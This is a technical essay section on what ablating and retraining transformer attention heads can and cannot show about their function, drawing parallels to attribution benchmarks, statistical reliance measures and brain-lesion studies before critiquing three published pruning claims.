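### The four possible outcomes

An experimenter who removes a head, measures the harm F, retrains, and measures the remaining gap R to an equally trained unpruned model can get four results:

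| Outcome | Strongest claim it supports | What it does not show | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No harm, and no gap after retraining | The trained network does not need the head for this output | That the head contributes nothing, has a duplicate or has no function | Measure the direct effect, then remove the head together with likely substitutes |
| No harm, but a gap after retraining | The trained network does not need the head for this output, but learned less from the extra training without it | That the head was doing the job before | Repeat with other random seeds and longer training |
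| Harm, then recovery | The trained network depended on the head's output, and a network without the head can do the task | What the head did, or that other components learned to do it | Replace zeros with means, test the function directly, then remove the apparent replacements |
| Harm, and no recovery | The trained network depended on the head's output, and this amount of retraining did not make up for it | That the task requires the head | Train longer, and train a network without the head from the start |

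"No harm" should mean harm below a limit the experimenter chose in advance, on a measure that can register partial damage, such as the logit difference. If the measurement error is 0.05, a result of zero cannot rule out harm of that size. The phrase "depended on the head's output" leaves open whether the output carried information or was a constant that later layers had adapted to.

The second outcome can happen in a model that had not finished learning. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.00 with or without some head, and extra training brings the intact model to 1.80 but the pruned one only to 1.95. F is then zero and R is 0.15. The head made no difference to what the model had already learned, but it would have helped the model learn more.

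### No harm leaves idle and covered heads undecided

An idle head and a fully covered head give the same result when removed alone, so the result cannot shift the odds between them. Suppose a researcher expects 60 of a model's 100 heads to be idle, 30 to be covered, and 10 to be neither, and that only removing one of those 10 does visible harm. If removing a head does no visible harm, the probability that it is idle rises from 60 per cent to 60/90, or 67 per cent. That increase comes entirely from ruling out the 10, and the odds of idle against covered stay at two to one.

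Self-repair is usually incomplete. Rushing and Nanda found that removing a head that mattered typically left some damage, so careful measurement is worthwhile because it should catch many covered heads. If half of the covered heads in the example showed measurable harm when removed, 15 would remain among the harmless ones, and the probability that a harmless head is idle would rise to 60/75, or 80 per cent.

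However, the repair is incomplete only on average. In the 410-million-parameter model that Gupta and colleagues tested, removing the heads that retrieve the right name slightly increased the logit difference. A researcher using a stricter limit on harm would have classed those heads as idle with even more confidence. Greater precision therefore improves the odds of classifying heads correctly across many heads, but it doesn't establish whether any particular head is idle.

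A third possibility, besides the head being idle or covered, is that it contributes to a sum larger than the task requires. Singh and colleagues found this with the induction heads in their small transformer.

An engineer who only wants a faster model needs to know that the pruned model still performs well, but not what the removed heads did. When Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads, the model processed up to 17.5 per cent more examples per second on large batches. But an engineer who plans to remove more heads later also needs to know whether the remaining heads are compensating for the removed ones, because the next head removed might be one that was compensating.

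### Recovery shows spare capacity, and little about what the head did

Recovery after retraining is expected whether the head was idle, was covered, or did something essential that the other weights could learn. A large F makes an idle head less likely, but F is measured before retraining, and the recovery adds nothing to that evidence.

The extreme case of retraining is to train a network from random weights without the head. A layer sums its heads' contributions, and in a standard transformer the heads differ at the start only in their random initial values. Training without the sixth head of a layer is therefore the same experiment, apart from chance, as training without the seventh, since both test a layer with one head fewer. The result cannot depend on what the sixth head did in another, finished network. Retraining a finished network after pruning falls between this case and no retraining.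 The heads' original roles still have some influence on the result, but that influence probably fades as training changes the weights.

In Singh and colleagues' model, for example, networks trained from the start with only one second-layer head all learned the task, whichever head it was. Seven of those eight networks lacked Head 3, the strongest head in the full model, so judged by final score alone, Head 3 would have seemed no more important than the weakest head.

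The course of the recovery adds some information to the final score, since a quick recovery points to a mismatch and a long plateau to rebuilding. But speed mainly reflects how hard the missing ability is to rebuild from what is left, rather than how important the head was. A vital head could be replaced faster than a minor one if a nearby head could already do part of its job and the minor head had no such substitute.

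### What retraining can establish

Retraining answers one question that no test on a frozen network can, which is whether the task depends on having that head at all. Let t be a loss that counts as good enough. For any retrained weights w_S,

min over w of L(w, heads S off) ≤ L(w_S, heads S off)

If the right-hand side is below t, a network of this shape can do the task without the heads S, and one successful run is enough to prove it. The proof concerns only the task as the test data define it, so it doesn't show whether the network still does the heads' job or does the task without it.

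Failure, meaning a retrained loss above t, is much less conclusive, because the experimenter has tried only one way of training the pruned network and other weights might have done better. The Li and colleagues pretraining experiments show that the training route matters, since a network trained without certain heads from the start did better than one that lost the same heads late.

A failure to recover is more informative if the experimenter reports how the gap between the pruned and original networks shrinks with retraining. Suppose the gap after 1, 2, 4 and 8 billion tokens is 0.30, 0.21, 0.15 and 0.11. More training would probably close most of it. If the gaps are instead 0.30, 0.26, 0.25 and 0.25, there may be a real limit to recovery, although a plateau can end in a sudden drop. It also helps to remove the same number of random heads and retrain in the same way. If the network recovers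 from losing the random heads but not the chosen ones, the retraining budget was at least large enough to make up for losing that many typical heads.

Occasionally the network's structure shows that a set of heads is necessary, however much retraining follows the pruning. In a translation transformer, the encoder-decoder heads are the only path from the source sentence to the translation, so, as Voita and colleagues note, "without decoder-encoder attention no translation can happen". But this argument applies only to these heads as a group. Any one of them may still be replaceable, and Budhraja and colleagues' translation model lost less than 2 BLEU with only one encoder-decoder head per layer.

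### Similar problems in other fields

#### Erasing pixels and retraining

Feature attribution methods score how much each part of an input, such as each pixel of an image, mattered to a model's decision. A common way to check the scores is to erase the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far accuracy falls. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) argue for retraining the model on images with pixels erased before measuring accuracy, because otherwise the model is tested on a kind of image that was not in its training data.

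An experiment on image classifiers gives good reason to distrust a large F when zeros replace a head's output. The experiment erased 90 per cent of the pixels in each image at random. Without retraining, a classifier's accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but classifiers trained on the altered images reached 63.53 per cent. So most of the original drop came from the unfamiliarity of the images rather than the loss of information.

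The main objection to retraining is that the retrained classifier is no longer the model under study, a limitation that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) point out that the retrained classifier can learn to use informative pixels that the original model ignored, which makes a correct attribution look poor. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise treats the result as better evidence about the dataset than about a particular model. Correlated inputs make the problem worse. In a simulation in *Re-Visiting Explainable AI Evaluation Metrics to Identify The Most Informative Features* (2025), the score was still 0.790 after two rounds of removing the most informative variable and refitting, and fell to 0.754 only after a third.

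Song, Cha and Seo (2023) prove in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that an attribution method can improve its score by discarding all its information about the model. In their example, an image has two random black or white pixels, and the correct label is the colour of the first. A map that shows which pixel a model relies on will sometimes mark the second, and erasing that pixel leaves the label readable from the first. A map that always marks the first pixel, whatever the model does, gets the best possible score because erasing that pixel always removes the label.

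The layout of the erased pixels also affects accuracy. Song and colleagues erased half of each bird photograph before retraining. Accuracy was 71 per cent when the erased pixels were scattered at random and 28 per cent when they formed a single random rectangle. Neither layout was based on information about the model. For a similar reason, removing a block of neighbouring layers from a transformer might do more lasting damage than scattered removals, regardless of what the heads in the block were doing.

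The parallel between erasing pixels and removing heads is limited because the two delete different things. Erasing a pixel deletes information from the input, and training can't bring it back unless other pixels carry it too, so recovery is evidence of redundancy in the data. Removing a head usually deletes a computation but leaves the text intact. The network can learn to do that computation elsewhere, so recovery in this case is evidence of spare capacity in the network.

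Cai and colleagues' remedy may carry over better. They retrain only the final classification layer, so the model being tested stays closer to the one the explanation was about.

#### One model and a whole class of models

Statisticians have drawn a distinction much like the one between F and R. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a model's reliance on a variable as its expected loss with that variable scrambled, divided by its normal loss. A value of 1 means no reliance, and 2 means that scrambling doubles the loss. The difference between the two losses, rather than their ratio, is very similar to F.

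Another common procedure is to fit a model twice, once with the variable and once without, and compare the losses. Fisher and colleagues call this algorithm reliance. They object that because it involves two models, "it does not measure how much either individual model relies on" the variable. The same objection applies to R.

They also propose a third quantity, model class reliance, which is the range of reliance across all models that predict nearly as well as a reference model. Suppose two thermometers always agree, and a model predicts ice cream sales from the first. Scrambling the first thermometer's readings ruins this model's predictions. A model refitted without that thermometer predicts just as well, because it can use the second. Across all good models, reliance on the first thermometer therefore ranges from none to heavy.

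A network that does well after pruning and retraining is a good model that doesn't rely on the head, so the range of reliance across good models starts at zero. This doesn't show where in that range the original network was. Showing that the task requires the head would mean searching all good models and finding that even the lowest reliance is high. Fisher and colleagues could do this for simpler kinds of model but left neural networks as an open problem.

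The comparison fails because a thermometer is the same variable in every model, but a head can't be matched across networks in that way. Head 9.6 of one network has no natural counterpart in another, since swapping the weights of two heads in a layer changes their index numbers without changing the network's output. A claim about all good networks therefore has to be about a function, such as copying the right name, or about how many heads a layer has.

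#### Silenced and destroyed brain areas

Neuroscientists can silence a brain area for a few hours or destroy it permanently, and the two can give opposite results. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) trained rats to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex with a drug badly disrupted the skill in all five rats tested. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days later the rat performed as well as before.

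The same pattern appeared in zebra finches. Silencing a small brain area called Nif made the birds' songs almost unstructured. Birds that had lost Nif permanently did not sing for two days after surgery, but when they started again they sang much as before, so they could not have relearned the song by practising. Recordings from a few birds pointed to the cause. Nif normally excites HVC, another area, which controls the song. When HVC lost its input from Nif, its activity collapsed, then returned to normal over the following hours and days.

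Otchy and colleagues therefore distinguish an instructive brain area, which supplies essential information or computation, from a permissive one, whose activity only keeps other circuits working normally. A head that only writes a large constant, as in Nanda's example, would be permissive.

This parallel is weakest on recovery. A frozen transformer has no process like the one that readjusted HVC, so the damage from removing a head doesn't lessen over time. Retraining can adjust the network, but it usually does so through practice on the task, which the bird experiments ruled out as the cause of recovery. A recovered score after ordinary retraining is therefore much weaker evidence that the head was merely permissive. Adjusting only a few biases, on text that doesn't exercise the function, would match the bird experiments more closely.

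Even in animals, recovery after losing a brain area can be interpreted in more than one way. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* notes that the lost area may never have been involved, or that another may have compensated for it. In one well-studied case, researchers found the answer by destroying two areas together, the equivalent of pruning heads jointly. According to *Methods matter*, destroying either of two areas that can trigger eye movements causes only a temporary deficit, but destroying both causes a lasting one.

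### Three published claims

#### "Specialised heads are pruned last, so they are important"

Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder as the gates closed, so the order of pruning shows which heads were hardest for the rest of the encoder to replace. This is narrower than their claim that heads with positional and syntactic roles are "pruned last and hence shown to be most important" for translation. A head that was essential before pruning could be among the first removed if the rest of the encoder could easily relearn its job.

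The result also depends on which weights could adapt. If Voita and colleagues had not frozen the decoder, some of the heads that survived longest might have been easier to replace.

The roles probably did not survive pruning by luck. With 17 of 48 encoder heads left, the model for film subtitles still had every role that Voita and colleagues had identified. If the 17 had been chosen at random, a role performed by only one head would have had a 35 per cent chance (17/48) of surviving, and a role shared by three heads would have had a 74 per cent chance. Voita and colleagues found several heads for some grammatical relations, so the survival of those roles is weak evidence against luck. But only one head per model specialised in rare words, and if a few other roles also had a single head, a random selection would be unlikely to keep every role.

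Another part of the same paper gives better evidence of which heads matter in the original network. Voita and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the score of the model's top choice and works backwards, dividing credit for that score among the components that contributed to it. The method requires no pruning or retraining. In each layer, a few heads received much more credit than the others, and these were largely the positional heads. Because the method measures only shares of credit, it could still overrate a head that other components could replace.

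The pruning result supports the conclusion that many specialised heads contributed to the original translations and were relatively hard to replace, but it does not show that the heads pruned early were unimportant.

#### "Interpretation does not inform pruning"

Budhraja and colleagues conclude that "interpretation of attention heads does not strongly inform pruning". They retrained after every removal, so their results show which heads a network can learn to work without. Findings about what heads do in a trained network could be correct and still not help predict this. Budhraja and colleagues also make a more careful claim, that a head's importance does not directly imply that it is hard to prune, and this claim is well supported.

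Their evidence on the location of heads is less uniform than they suggest. In one experiment they removed random heads from the translation model while leaving one of the three kinds of attention with the fewest heads. These are the BLEU scores after retraining:

| Heads removed | Fewest left in encoder self-attention | Fewest left in encoder-decoder attention | Fewest left in decoder self-attention |
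|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 28.96 | 29.00 | 29.13 |
| 60% | 28.48 | 28.78 | 28.48 |
| 75% | 27.95 | 27.96 | 28.04 |
| 82% | 27.24 | 26.95 | 27.83 |

Leaving the fewest heads in decoder self-attention was best in three cases out of four, and leaving the fewest in encoder self-attention was never best, although Budhraja and colleagues state that each of the three arrangements was best at least once. Most of the differences are small compared with the spread between random draws, which was roughly 0.2 BLEU. The lead of 0.59 BLEU at 82 per cent pruning is less likely to be due to chance. Perhaps the kind of attention matters little until few heads are left.

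One study of BERT compared removing all heads from the middle layers with removing all heads from the same number of layers split between the top and the bottom. Removing the middle-layer heads gave lower accuracy in 14 of 16 comparisons. The study focused on the middle layers because earlier research had found that heads there spread their attention more widely, so here a finding about the heads' behaviour seemed to predict which heads were harder to prune.

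Part of the effect may come from removing heads in neighbouring layers. On MNLI, removing the heads in the bottom six layers gave 79.3 per cent accuracy, slightly worse than the 80.1 per cent for the middle six. Splitting the removals between the top three and bottom three layers gave 81.7 per cent. But this can't be the whole explanation, because each set of six is made up of neighbouring layers, and on movie reviews removing the middle six layers' heads lowered accuracy clearly more than removing those in the top six or the bottom six.

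The results support only the narrower claim that a head's location is a poor guide to pruning a translation model that will then be retrained, at least while a fair number of heads remain. The experiments did not test whether knowing a head's function helps. To test this, one would remove all the syntactic heads from one copy of a model and the same number of other heads from the same layers of another copy, then compare the two before and after retraining.

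#### "Prunable heads are redundant"

Michel and colleagues' claim that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model" holds for the models and test sets they used. It means that most heads, considered one at a time, are not needed for the output being tested.

Calling a head "redundant" without qualification can suggest that it has a duplicate or that it does nothing, and a harmless removal shows neither. Removing several heads together can also do damage even if removing any one of them alone is harmless, as Michel and colleagues' own cumulative removals showed.

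*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* disputes the assumption that the model never needed the capacity of heads fixed on the first token. It studies BLOOM models, which use ALiBi to lower each attention score in proportion to distance, at a fixed rate that differs from head to head. In four BLOOM models of different sizes, between 31 and 44 per cent of heads had collapsed onto the first token. These heads were concentrated at the same end of each layer's numbering, which suggests that the architecture helped to cause the collapse.

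Schallon attributes the collapse of heads to the steepest distance penalties, but by the paper's own formula, the collapsed heads mostly have the weakest penalties. With 16 heads per layer, the penalty per token is 2 to the power −(h + 1)/2, where h is the head's number counting from zero. At a distance of 500 tokens, the penalty is about 354 for the first head and 2 for the last, and most of the collapsed heads have high numbers. A more likely explanation is that only these heads can still attend to the first token from far away.

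Either way, the pattern weakens the case that collapsed heads are surplus. If the position scheme determines which heads collapse, the number of collapsed heads is a poor measure of how many the task could do without. Schallon's conclusion that such heads are not redundant also goes too far, because training new heads in their place does not show what the old ones did.
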